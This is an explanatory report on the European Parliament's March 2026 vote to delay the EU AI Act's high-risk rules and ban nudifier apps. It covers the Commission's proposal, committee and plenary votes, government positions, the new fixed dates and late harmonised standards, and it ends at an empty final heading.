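# The European Parliament's March 2026 vote to delay the AI Act's high-risk rules and ban nudifier apps

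## The AI Act and the proposal to amend it

On 26 March 2026 the European Parliament voted 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions, to adopt its negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill to amend the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. According to Parliament's press release on the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the position would delay the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, until 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and policing, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. It would also ban "nudifier" systems, which use AI to make sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent. Providers would have until 2 November 2026 to comply with the rules on watermarking AI-generated content.

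Parliament then negotiated with the Council, which represents the governments of the member states. The resulting law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has been in force since 27 July 2026. The negotiations left the two high-risk dates unchanged but altered the nudifier ban and the watermarking deadline.

### How the AI Act sorts systems

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It treats AI as a product that must meet certain requirements before anyone may sell it, much as EU law has long treated lifts and toys. Its broad definition of an AI system, as reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), covers any machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

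Most of the Act's duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional activity. The Act covers providers based outside the EU if they sell a system in the EU or if people there use the system's output. It does not cover purely military or national security systems, or systems that exist solely for scientific research.

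The duties the Act imposes depend mostly on what a system is for. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers practices that the Act bans. At the time of the March vote there were eight, including social scoring, scraping faces from the internet to build facial recognition databases, and reading employees' emotions at work. The nudifier ban has since become the ninth. The second level covers high-risk systems, which may go on sale if they meet a long list of requirements. Systems at the third level carry only transparency duties. One of these, the marking obligation in Article 50(2), requires providers to make AI-generated content detectable by machines, and is informally called watermarking. Other systems, such as spam filters, face almost no rules, although the original Act expected all providers and deployers to ensure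 that their staff understood the AI they worked with.

The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. It regulates these models by their capabilities rather than their use, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from the European Parliament's research service. The March vote mainly concerned AI systems, especially high-risk ones, rather than models.

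### Two routes into the high-risk class

A system can be high-risk because of its use. Annex III of the Act lists these uses under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice. Lawyers also call these Annex III systems "stand-alone". Article 6(3) exempts those that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they do a narrow procedural task or only prepare for an assessment. The exemption never covers systems that profile people.

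The other route to high-risk status is through product safety law. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as medical devices, toys, lifts and machinery. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the product before it is sold. The Commission's overview gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. For some Annex I products, including civil aircraft, the Act's requirements apply only once they are incorporated into the sector's own rules.

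The two routes lead to the same requirements, but they have different start dates and different lobbies. When lift makers complain of duplication, they can point to an existing safety regime, which makers of hiring software mostly lack.

### What the duties look like for a hiring tool

A tool that reads CVs, compares them with a job description and gives a recruiter a ranked list closely matches a high-risk example in *Employment*, the European Commission's page of worked examples. The tool is high-risk even though recruiters can override the ranking, because its scores are still a primary input to the decision and could lower the ranking of women or candidates with disabilities. A tool that only schedules interviews can use the exemption from the high-risk class. One that helps applicants improve their own CVs is outside the hiring category because the employer has no control over it.

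Before selling the ranking tool, its provider has to do roughly the following.

Under Article 9, the provider must run a risk management system for as long as the tool is in use. It must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, take measures against them, and test the result against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance. Under Article 10, its data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, and it must examine the data for bias. This is probably the hardest requirement for a hiring tool to meet, because a tool trained on ten years of one company's hiring decisions will learn whatever prejudices went into them.

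The provider must also write technical documentation showing that the tool meets the requirements, and keep it for ten years. It must build in automatic logging and supply instructions that give the tool's accuracy and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. Article 14 requires a design that lets a human oversee the tool in practice. The recruiter must be able to interpret a score, disregard it, or stop the system, and to stay alert to "automation bias", the habit of trusting whatever the machine recommends. The tool must also meet requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the company needs a quality management system covering all these obligations.

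The last step before sale is the conformity assessment, which demonstrates that the system meets the requirements. For every Annex III area except biometrics, *Article 43*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets out a procedure in which the provider checks its own work. The European Union's amending regulation confirms that, within Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors. So no independent inspector checks the hiring tool before it goes on sale. The provider signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark, and registers the tool in an EU database. A national market surveillance authority may investigate later.

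Technical standards matter a great deal under self-assessment, because a provider must judge for itself whether its data is "sufficiently representative", a phrase that sets no numerical threshold. Harmonised standards specify what meets the requirement, and once the EU cites one in its Official Journal, a provider who follows it is presumed to comply. Those standards were late, which became the main argument for the delay.

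The employer who buys the tool is a deployer and has fewer duties than the provider, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*. The employer must use the tool according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it controls the input data, it must ensure that they are relevant and representative. It must keep the logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the tool presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. It must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, and tell job applicants when such a system is involved in decisions about them.

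### The original timetable

None of these duties applied on the day of the March vote. The Act was scheduled to take effect in stages over three years. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/1689* (2024) lists the dates, and *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024), a notice from the German occupational safety body KAN, matches them to chapters of the law.

| Original date | What was to start applying |
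|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on general-purpose models, governance, most penalties, and the bodies that carry out outside assessments |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the rest, including the duties for Annex III systems and the marking obligation |
| 2 August 2027 | The duties for Annex I systems |

By late 2025 the first two stages had taken effect on schedule. The third and largest stage was less than nine months away when the Commission proposed to delay it.

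### What the Commission proposed

On 19 November 2025 the Commission, the EU's executive, proposed COM(2025) 836, an omnibus, meaning a bill that amends several laws at once. It would amend the AI Act and, in a small way, the EU's civil aviation regulation. The explanatory memorandum in the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) describes a conditional delay as the first of its measures. The high-risk duties would start a transition period after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support tools were available, or on a fixed final date if that came sooner. Parliament later removed the condition and kept only fixed dates.

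The rest of the bill was a mixed bag:

- Small mid-caps, companies that have just outgrown the EU definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise, would get some of the same relief as smaller firms, including simpler documentation and special consideration when authorities set fines.
- The duty to train staff in AI would pass from companies to the Commission and national governments, who would merely encourage it.
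- Providers using the Article 6(3) escape clause would no longer have to register their systems in the EU database.
- Any provider or deployer could process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, under safeguards. The original Act allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems.
- The AI Office, the Commission's own supervisor, would take over many systems built on general-purpose models or embedded in very large online platforms.
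- Generative systems already on the market would get six extra months to comply with the marking obligation.

There was no nudifier ban in it.

The Commission said it proposed the delay because preparations had fallen behind. Member states were late in designating authorities and assessment bodies, and companies lacked standards, guidance and compliance tools. It argued that applying the rules on schedule would raise costs for businesses and public bodies and slow innovation. The Commission's own delays contributed to the problem. Article 6 required it to publish guidelines on which systems are high-risk by 2 February 2026, but its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) were still a draft that summer, open for comment until 23 July.

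The political pressure predated the missed deadlines. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on European competitiveness that the Commission had requested. He listed the burden of EU regulation among the obstacles facing technology companies. In July 2025 the heads of several dozen European companies, including Airbus and ASML, signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause in the Act. By then the Commission had started its own programme to lighten regulation, and the AI bill is part of that programme's seventh omnibus package.

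The Commission also held three consultations in the spring and summer of 2025, which drew 718 responses, and a call for evidence in the autumn, which drew 513. In a separate survey, it heard from 106 smaller companies. The memorandum reports that the feedback "converged" on a need for simpler application of some digital rules, with some disagreement over the more tailored measures. This is the Commission's own summary, and it does not show that respondents agreed on which rules to postpone.

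The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, the study that normally compares the options for a new law. It called the amendments "technical in nature" and saw no options that it could meaningfully test. This is hard to reconcile with the bill, which involved choosing how long to postpone the high-risk rules and whether to tie them to a date or a condition. Parliament later chose differently on the second question. Instead of an assessment, the Commission provided a staff working document and an initial estimate that the bill could save €297.2 million to €433.2 million. The memorandum also maintained that the bill would not change the Act's effect on fundamental rights, since it left the substantive requirements for AI systems alone. The requirements do stay largely the same, but it is less obvious that the effect on rights does for someone whose CV goes through a ranking tool in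 2027, before those requirements apply.

The same package included two other bills. One, also called the digital omnibus, deals with data use and data protection, and the other would create European business wallets. According to *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules* (2026), a briefing by the law firm White & Case, the wider package would amend the General Data Protection Regulation, the ePrivacy Directive, the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity and the Data Act. The AI bill had the tightest deadline of the three because the rules it would postpone were otherwise due to start on 2 August 2026.

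### How an EU law comes about

The AI omnibus followed the ordinary legislative procedure, the EU's standard way of making law. The Commission writes a proposal, and Parliament and the Council each work out their own position on it. Negotiators from both then try to agree on one text in closed talks known as trilogues, which the Commission also attends. If they agree, Parliament and the Council each vote formally on that text. The law is then signed and published in the Official Journal, and it enters into force on the date it specifies.

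The AI Act itself moved at a more usual pace, taking more than three years from proposal to publication, compared with eight months for the omnibus. The Commission proposed it in April 2021. As European Sources Online records, the Council settled its position on 6 December 2022 and Parliament on 14 June 2023. The two reached an informal deal on 9 December 2023. Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, and it was published on 12 July 2024.

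Like its vote of 14 June 2023, Parliament's vote of 26 March 2026 gave its negotiators a mandate. According to the press release, talks with the Council "can now begin". The vote did not change the law, so the day after it, the provider of the hiring tool still faced a start date of 2 August 2026. That date would have remained in place if the talks had failed or continued into August.

The March text no longer has any formal standing. On 16 June Parliament voted on the version agreed with the Council, and according to a footnote in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), this new position replaces the March amendments. The agreed version was published on 24 July. EU laws often enter into force twenty days after publication, as the AI Act did, but that would have missed the old deadline. The legislators therefore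 chose the third day after publication, 27 July, which was six days before the deadline, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* (2026) notes.

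## How the Parliament's committees and plenary reached their position

Two of Parliament's committees shared responsibility for the omnibus. The Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) deals with product rules, and the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE) deals with policing, borders and personal data, so together they covered both routes into the high-risk class. Each named a rapporteur, the member who drafts the committee's text and later negotiates it with the Council. The transport, culture and legal affairs committees gave opinions, according to Parliament's June resolution (European Parliament, 2026).

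IMCO and LIBE had named their rapporteurs by 19 January 2026, according to *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026), a brief from the Brussels news agency Agence Europe. IMCO chose Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), and LIBE chose Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal group Renew Europe. McNamara already co-chaired Parliament's working group on the AI Act's implementation. Kokalari had worked on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as a shadow rapporteur, a member who follows a file for a political group other than the rapporteur's.

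### What the rapporteurs wanted

In their February draft report, the rapporteurs agreed with the Commission that a delay was "necessary", and they gave much the same reasons in the explanatory statement quoted in PPC Land's *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline*. But they replaced the Commission's conditional start with fixed dates, so that companies would know in advance when their duties began.

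By then, FESI, the sporting goods industry's federation, had already lobbied both rapporteurs, sending them a position paper and proposed amendments, according to an update on the European Outdoor Group's *Projects & Resources* page. FESI did not get the single deadline it wanted for Annex I and Annex III systems, but it saw the removal of the Commission's condition as a response to its call for legal certainty.

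Kokalari wanted much more than a delay. In *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, the European Parliament's press release on the committee vote, she called for rules that "remove overlaps with sectoral legislation" and for less fragmentation between member states. She thought, for example, that Europe should not punish a company for adding an AI feature to a product that is already safe. When talks with the Council stalled after the vote, she said the Council had to show it was serious about cutting bureaucracy and overlapping rules, according to *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*, an article from the IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. The Council had backed the same start dates as Parliament, so the dates were not the obstacle.

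McNamara's comment in the press release has a different emphasis and does not mention competitiveness. He was glad that "at least the centrist parties" could accept the compromise and that it included a ban on nudification apps, which he believed citizens expected of their legislators.

### The committee compromise

McNamara singled out the compromise's addition of a nudifier ban. A scandal over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok had put the subject on the agenda after the Commission published its bill.

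The committees also rewrote several of the Commission's other proposals. *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members before the plenary vote, lists the changes. The committees restored a simpler form of registration for systems that use the exemption from the high-risk class. They also restored companies' role in training their staff, tightened the conditions for using sensitive personal data to correct bias, and cut the extra time for watermarking from six months to three. Finally, they reduced the AI Act's requirements for products that already have their own safety laws, a change Kokalari had pushed for.

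Most items on this list restore something the Commission had wanted to remove. This fits a warning in a longer briefing by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) that simplification could upset the "fragile equilibrium" of the original negotiations on the AI Act. The changes to the product rules, however, were more deregulatory than the Commission had proposed. Members who cared mainly about fundamental rights and members who cared mainly about manufacturers could therefore each find a reason to vote for the package.

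On 18 March the two committees adopted it by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions.

### The plenary vote

Eight days later, the full Parliament took up the committees' report, A10-0073/2026, with 117 amendments to consider. The European Parliament's *Résultats des votes* (2026), the official list of results, shows that all 83 amendments from the committees passed, most of them in a single block vote. It also shows that Parliament rejected 32 of the 34 amendments from political groups and that the other two lapsed.

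The European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) had tabled 14 of the failed amendments, the far-right Europe of Sovereign Nations (ESN) nine, the nationalist Patriots for Europe six and The Left five. The EPP, the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), Renew and the Greens tabled none, so these centre groups had evidently agreed not to change the committee text.

The groups on the right mostly wanted lighter rules. The Patriots proposed letting smaller companies follow a simplified version of some core high-risk duties, including those on risk management, data and conformity assessment. Parliament rejected this relief by 427 votes to 206. In a separate vote, it rejected by 479 to 112 the part of the proposal that would have limited the relief to systems trained on computers located in the EU. The Patriots also tried to delete the article expanding the AI Office's powers, which Parliament rejected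 by 443 to 195. None of the 34 amendments with a vote count got more than 220 votes in favour.

Groups on both the right and the left tried to change the clause on the high-risk start dates. The ECR's version lost by 195 to 439, the Patriots' by 189 to 438 and The Left's by 66 to 552. The Left also tried to delete the extra time for watermarking, and lost by 67 to 540.

A few parts of the committee text met substantial opposition. Members voted 444 to 176, with 12 abstentions, to restore the registration duty for exempt systems. The ECR had requested this roll call, which was the closest recorded vote on any committee amendment. Members also voted 464 to 161 for a clause on AI in very large online platforms. It would let the country where a platform has its main base enforce the rules if the Commission had not opened its own case.

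Then came the vote on the amended bill as a whole. Counting the names in the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2026) gives this breakdown:

| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPP (centre-right) | 167 | 0 | 0 |
| S&D (centre-left) | 101 | 2 | 3 |
| Patriots for Europe (nationalist right) | 83 | 0 | 0 |
| ECR (conservative right) | 74 | 0 | 0 |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 57 | 0 | 12 |
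| Greens/European Free Alliance | 38 | 7 | 3 |
| The Left | 9 | 25 | 3 |
| ESN (far right) | 25 | 0 | 2 |
| Members outside any group | 15 | 11 | 0 |
| **Total** | **569** | **45** | **23** |

The majority was unusually large for a contested vote that day. A vote to open negotiations on a law about returning irregular migrants passed by only 389 to 206.

The three groups on the right had just lost 29 amendments between them, but none of their members voted against the result. In the ECR Group's undated statement *AI Omnibus falls short of delivering real relief for Europe's innovators*, Piotr Müller, who speaks for the group in IMCO, called the compromise "not the worst possible outcome" and complained that it did too little for smaller businesses. Their grudging support was understandable, since for anyone who found the AI Act too heavy, a modest delay was better than the full set of duties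 in August. But when Parliament voted on the final text in June, most ECR and Patriots members abstained.

The Left cast more than half of the votes against, but nine of its members voted in favour, eight of them from Italy's Five Star Movement. Eleven of the twelve liberals who abstained hold French seats. Five members later corrected their recorded voting intentions, which does not change the result. Three of them were French Socialists who switched from voting in favour to abstaining.

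After the vote, members sent the bill back to the committees for negotiations with the Council. Parliament filed the adopted amendments under the reference P10_TA(2026)0098.

### Why it moved so fast

The plenary vote came 127 days after the Commission's proposal and 129 days before 2 August 2026. The AI Act took about 26 months to reach the same stage.

The delay had to become law before the high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August, so the institutions planned backwards from that date. Under the timetable that FESI passed on to its members, the committees would vote on 18 March and the plenary a week later. Talks with the Council would take place in March and April, followed by a final vote in June and entry into force on 1 August.

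The Council had been hurrying since December. Denmark, which held the Council's six-month rotating presidency, prepared a discussion paper for a meeting on 15 December, less than four weeks after the proposal. In that paper, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (part on AI)* (2025), the Danes called it "of utmost importance to move as fast as possible". They asked for first opinions, although they acknowledged that governments were probably still analysing the bill and that national parliaments had probably not finished with it.

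*EU lawmakers endorse position on AI Act changes, initiate negotiations* (2026), from the regulatory news service MLex, mentions a first political meeting between Parliament's negotiators, the Council and the Commission, planned for the day of the vote. The law firm Pinsent Masons expected technical meetings to begin that day too and to run through Easter.

Parliament and the Council already agreed on the dates, which helped. Kai Zenner, who runs the office of the German EPP member Axel Voss, had predicted in June 2025 that substantial revisions would take longer to negotiate than a change of dates, as Andrews reported for the IAPP in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*. The omnibus included both kinds of change, and all of it was handled in a hurry, including provisions that had no August deadline.

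### The governments that had asked for a delay

Governments had been arguing about a delay for more than seven months by the time Parliament appointed its rapporteurs. Poland put the idea on the ministers' agenda, and Czechia asked for one of the longest delays.

Poland held the Council presidency in the first half of 2025. According to a later presidency paper for the Council of the EU, it organised a debate that March on how companies could comply with both the AI Act and the EU's data protection law. *Poland puts pausing enforcement of the AI Act on EU ministers' table* (Bertuzzi, 2025) describes a Polish note from early June that proposed delaying the AI Act and other digital laws wherever technical standards were not yet available. Poland wanted to reduce the burden on smaller companies and high-risk uses in particular. The EU had already used such a "stop-the-clock" measure for its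 sustainability rules.

Telecommunications ministers discussed the idea in public session in Luxembourg on 6 June. According to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation*, the Polish state secretary Dariusz Standerski argued for stopping the clock. Jan Kavalírek, Czechia's deputy minister of industry and trade, then asked for a two-year delay, saying the Act's "scale and complexity" called for more time, especially for private companies.

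Reports differ on how much he wanted to delay. According to Andrews, he wanted to delay every part of the Act not yet in place. According to *AI Regulation*, from the German technology news site heise online, he wanted to delay only some of those parts. A two-year delay to everything would have moved the rules on general-purpose models to August 2027, the Annex III duties to August 2028 and the Annex I duties to August 2029. Parliament voted to delay the Annex III duties by sixteen months and the Annex I duties by twelve, and the rules on general-purpose models had started on time in August 2025. Parliament therefore backed a delay to the high-risk rules, as the Czechs wanted, but a shorter one than they had asked for.

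Heise online considered Czechia further along than Germany in preparing to apply the Act, so Czechia does not seem to have been covering for its own lateness. Its government had approved an implementation plan on 28 May, nine days before the ministers met. It had also wanted a lighter law for years. During its Council presidency in 2022, Czechia pushed for a narrower definition of AI and a shorter list of high-risk systems, according to *Evropský akt o umělé inteligenci a Česká republika*, a Czech briefing paper from i-star.cz.

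The same paper's statement that other countries rejected the Czech request for a two-year delay is probably too strong, at least for June 2025. Neither Andrews nor heise online mentions a vote, and ministers could not have amended the Act themselves, because only the Commission can propose EU legislation.

Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, was also open to longer deadlines that day because the standards were late. Caroline Stage Olsen of Denmark wanted a moratorium on new digital rules. Spain's minister, Oscar López Águeda, objected. He supported simplification but not deregulation, and said the aim was "synchronizing our clocks", not stopping them. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, would not rule out postponing parts of the Act if standards and guidelines were not ready. Five months later she had a bill that would postpone parts of it.

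The requests continued in the autumn. In a note of 23 September, the Danish presidency confirmed that the standards were late and asked governments whether this could justify a "pause". Agence Europe's *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act* reports a split among governments, though a news agency's account is weaker evidence than a government's own paper. *Poland seeks delay of EU AI Act penalties for high-risk systems*, from the digital policy project CADE, covers an informal paper in which Poland proposed a narrower change. Fines for high-risk systems would be suspended for six to twelve months, while national authorities kept their oversight powers. The Commission instead chose to postpone the duties themselves.

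After the Commission published the bill, governments objected to making the rules' start date depend on support measures. In December, Denmark offered them three options: the Commission's mechanism, a version that gave member states a stronger role, and a timeline that did not depend on support measures. According to MLex's *EU countries question proposed approach for delaying AI Act’s key duties*, governments objected to a lack of clear criteria, predictability and involvement.

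By a deadline of 26 February 2026, 21 governments had sent written comments on the Council's reworked version of the European Commission's bill, which by then had fixed dates. Ireland called fixed extensions "essential" for legal certainty. Denmark also supported them, but wanted guidance on the high-risk rules at least six months before those rules applied.

Governments disagreed about adding a ban on nudifiers because of the August deadline. Spain had proposed a ban in the Council, and Ireland supported adding one. Belgium agreed with the aim but did not want it to hold up the rest of the bill. Finland opposed new prohibitions in the omnibus, since anything that complicated the negotiations would push the final law closer to the deadline. Parliament voted for the ban three weeks later despite that risk.

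Poland had started the discussion about delaying the AI Act's rules, but it opposed any extra time for watermarking, arguing that generative AI was developing quickly and users needed to know what they were looking at. Parliament allowed three extra months.

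## The new start dates for high-risk obligations

Parliament's position sets fixed start dates for the high-risk duties. Annex III systems would have to comply from 2 December 2027, and Annex I systems eight months later, from 2 August 2028. The Commission's bill contains the same dates, but as the latest the duties could start.

### The Commission's conditional start

The delay covers the first three sections of the AI Act's Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the requirements for those systems, and the obligations of providers, deployers and others in the supply chain. Under Article 1(31) of the European Commission's proposal, these sections would apply only after the Commission adopted a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. They would take effect six months after the decision for Annex III systems and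 twelve months after it for Annex I systems. If the decision never came, or came too late to make a difference, they would apply from the two backstop dates.

For a hiring tool, the start date would have been six months after the decision or 2 December 2027, whichever was earlier. A decision after 2 June 2027 would have had no effect on Annex III systems, and a decision after 2 August 2027 would have had no effect at all. The rules would have applied from the backstop date even without standards, although the Commission described the mechanism as linking the rules to the availability of standards.

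The bill left open what would count as adequate support. Its recital 22 says the support "may include" harmonised standards, common specifications (technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself) and Commission guidelines. On that wording, the Commission could apparently have started the countdown to the obligations without any standards, based only on its own guidelines. It had no deadline for deciding, and it would have been judging work that was partly its own. One decision would also have covered every high-risk use, from exam marking to border control, even if preparations were further along for some than for others.

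This was awkward for anyone planning a compliance budget. The Irish law firm William Fry wrote in its guide to the bill, *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025), that it did not know when the standards would be in place or when the Commission would decide. Since the bill might not pass, the firm advised companies to keep preparing.

### Fixed dates instead

The Council adopted fixed dates in its position of 13 March 2026, and Parliament did the same on 26 March. According to Inside Privacy (2026), the law firm Covington's blog, both worried that the trigger would leave companies unsure when the rules would take effect. They made the Commission's backstops the start dates, so the rules could no longer start earlier. Parliament therefore gave companies at least as much time as the Commission had offered, and possibly more.

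The main benefit for companies was more notice of when the rules would apply. Under the trigger, a provider might have had six months to finish its risk management system, documentation and testing. The final law, published on 24 July 2026, gave the provider of a hiring tool more than sixteen months.

Business groups were divided over these dates. The European Parliamentary Research Service reports that CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, proposed the same two dates that Parliament adopted. SME United, which represents smaller firms, wanted the start linked to harmonised standards and official guidance. Connect Europe and GSMA, for the telecoms industry, wanted the rules to start a year after the standards were in place. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, also supported the link to standards in an opinion adopted on 18 March, the same day that Parliament's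 committees voted to drop it. The split probably reflects differences in resources. Small companies need standards or guidance that explain what "sufficiently representative" data means, whereas large ones can pay lawyers and engineers to work it out.

Parliament's dates did not change in the talks with the Council. Article 113 of the AI Act, as amended by the European Union's regulation, keeps 2 August 2026 as the general start date and lists the exceptions. Point (c) sets the two new dates for Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, except Article 6(5), which requires the Commission to publish guidelines on which systems are high-risk.

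The Commission's bill had no such exception, so it would have postponed that duty along with everyone else's. Denmark had objected to a similar postponement in the Council's draft, calling it an "omission" in the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026). The exception for Article 6(5) partly meets that objection, but the law does not include the six-month lead time Denmark requested.

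The delay is sixteen months for Annex III systems and twelve for Annex I systems, which narrows the gap between their start dates from twelve months to eight. The Commission expected its own version of the delay to save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, according to the Parliamentary Research Service.

### Two products under three timetables

The CV-screening tool described earlier and the software that calculates a patient's dose in an insulin pump illustrate the effect. A part of a product is a safety component if its failure endangers health, under the amended definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act. A miscalculated dose endangers health, and an outside body has to assess the pump before sale, so the software is high-risk under Annex I.

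The table includes an invented date, 1 March 2027, for a decision by the Commission that its support measures were ready.

| Timetable | CV-screening tool | Dosing software in an insulin pump |
|---|---|---|
| Original AI Act | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Commission's trigger, with a decision on 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2028 |
| Commission's trigger, with no decision | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
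| Fixed dates | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Suppose the CV tool first goes on sale in October 2027. Under the original law, its provider would have had to complete a conformity assessment before selling it. The same would be true under the trigger if the decision came in March. Under the fixed dates, the provider can sell the tool without an assessment, and can generally keep doing so after December unless the design changes significantly. Until the duties start, the AI Act does not require the employer to tell applicants that the tool is involved in decisions about them. Data protection and discrimination law still apply, but they do not require the provider to complete the Act's checks before sale.

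The pump, by contrast, already needs an outside assessment under EU medical device law, so a twelve-month delay postpones only the AI-specific requirements, such as those on training data and logging. Parliament's March text would have applied the AI Act's requirements to such devices through medical device law. The final law made that change only for machinery, so the pump's maker has to comply with the Act directly.

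### What a harmonised standard does for a company

Harmonised standards are voluntary. A provider can develop its own method of meeting the Act's requirements, but it must document that method and be ready to defend it to a market surveillance authority that may disagree. A provider that follows a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity with the requirements the standard covers.

For example, a hiring tool's data must be sufficiently representative. A standard could specify which groups to compare, how to measure the differences between them and what to record. Without a standard, two careful providers could run quite different tests, and neither would know whether its test was enough.

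Standards can also determine who assesses a system. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, a provider of a biometric system may assess it internally if it has applied harmonised standards, but must use an outside body if neither standards nor common specifications exist. Some product safety laws give manufacturers a similar choice, and Recital 20 of the amending regulation confirms that they keep this choice when the product contains high-risk AI. Without a standard, these companies may have to pay for an outside assessment and wait their turn for it.

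### Why the standards were late

According to the European Parliament's timeline of the Act, updated in October 2026, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023 to write standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed the deadline. In June 2025 the Commission updated the request and gave them until August, but they missed that deadline too.

The order of events is probably part of the explanation. The Commission sent its request a month before Parliament settled its position on the original AI Act and fourteen months before the Act appeared in the Official Journal, so the people drafting the standards had to begin with requirements that legislators were still rewriting. The job was also large. A summary on Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, describes work in ten areas, including risk management, data governance, human oversight and cybersecurity.

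In October 2025 the two bodies adopted exceptional measures to speed up the standards, according to another Longterm Wiki summary. The measures let drafts go straight to publication after a successful vote at the public enquiry stage, when outsiders can comment. Even so, the new target was the fourth quarter of 2026, at least two months after the high-risk rules were due to start. This is good evidence that the Commission was right about the standards when it proposed the delay a month later, whatever one thinks of its remedy.

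### One standard so far

The first standard to emerge was EN 18286, on quality management systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a broader suite of standards and not specific to any sector. BSI, the British standards body, says in *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) that it supports compliance with Article 17 of the Act, which covers how a provider organises its compliance work.

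The quality management standard was available in July, but it gained legal force only on 14 October 2026, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision citing it. *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, an entry in the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, gives that date. Parliament's timeline lists the other standards as still under development that month.

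The provider of the hiring tool can now follow a recognised standard for its internal procedures, responsibilities and record-keeping, but it still has none for data quality or human oversight, which require the difficult judgements.

EN 18286 also gives a rough idea of the pace. Its public enquiry began on 30 October 2025, and its citation came eleven and a half months later, about three months after its adoption on 12 July. At that speed, a standard would have to enter public enquiry by mid-December 2026 to gain legal force before 2 December 2027. One case is weak evidence for a forecast, however. Some of the other standards may already be past public enquiry, and some may be harder to agree on, since quality management systems are more familiar than tests for bias in hiring.

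Makers of Annex I products may have to wait for a second set of standards. Under Recital 21 of the amending regulation, the Commission is to request further standards, or similar documents, for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and a product safety law. These should build on the harmonised standards for the AI Act, most of which do not exist yet.

On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about the EU institutions, asked the Commission to be more open about how CEN and CENELEC develop the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request matters because the standards will settle in practice much of what the Act leaves vague.

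### What the delay left alone

Some coverage of the omnibus gave the impression that the EU had postponed the AI Act as a whole. It had not. Much of the law already applied by August 2026, and most of the remainder started on time:

- The original eight bans have applied since February 2025. The omnibus added to them, with the new prohibitions applying from 2 December 2026.
- Companies still have to take measures on their staff's understanding of AI, although the omnibus made the duty weaker.
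- The rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Commission's power to fine the companies that provide those models began a year later, on 2 August 2026.
- The transparency duties in Article 50, such as telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot, started on 2 August 2026. Only the marking obligation had a later date, and only for generative systems already on the market.
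- National authorities and the AI Office could enforce whatever rules applied.

Other parts of Chapter III, including the procedures for conformity assessment and registration, also formally kept their original date. They have little practical effect until the classification rules in Section 1 apply, because no system formally counts as high-risk before then. Each member state also has an extra year, until 2 August 2027, to have a regulatory sandbox running, in which companies can test AI under an authority's supervision.

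The EU treated the lack of harmonised standards as a reason to postpone the high-risk rules, but it started the general-purpose model rules on schedule without any. According to Parliament's timeline, the Commission had not even requested standards for those models by October 2026. It points companies instead to a code of practice, which does not bring a presumption of conformity. A few large model developers can cope with that more easily than thousands of makers of hiring tools and medical devices, but the precedent still weakens the argument for waiting for standards.

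### How firm the dates are

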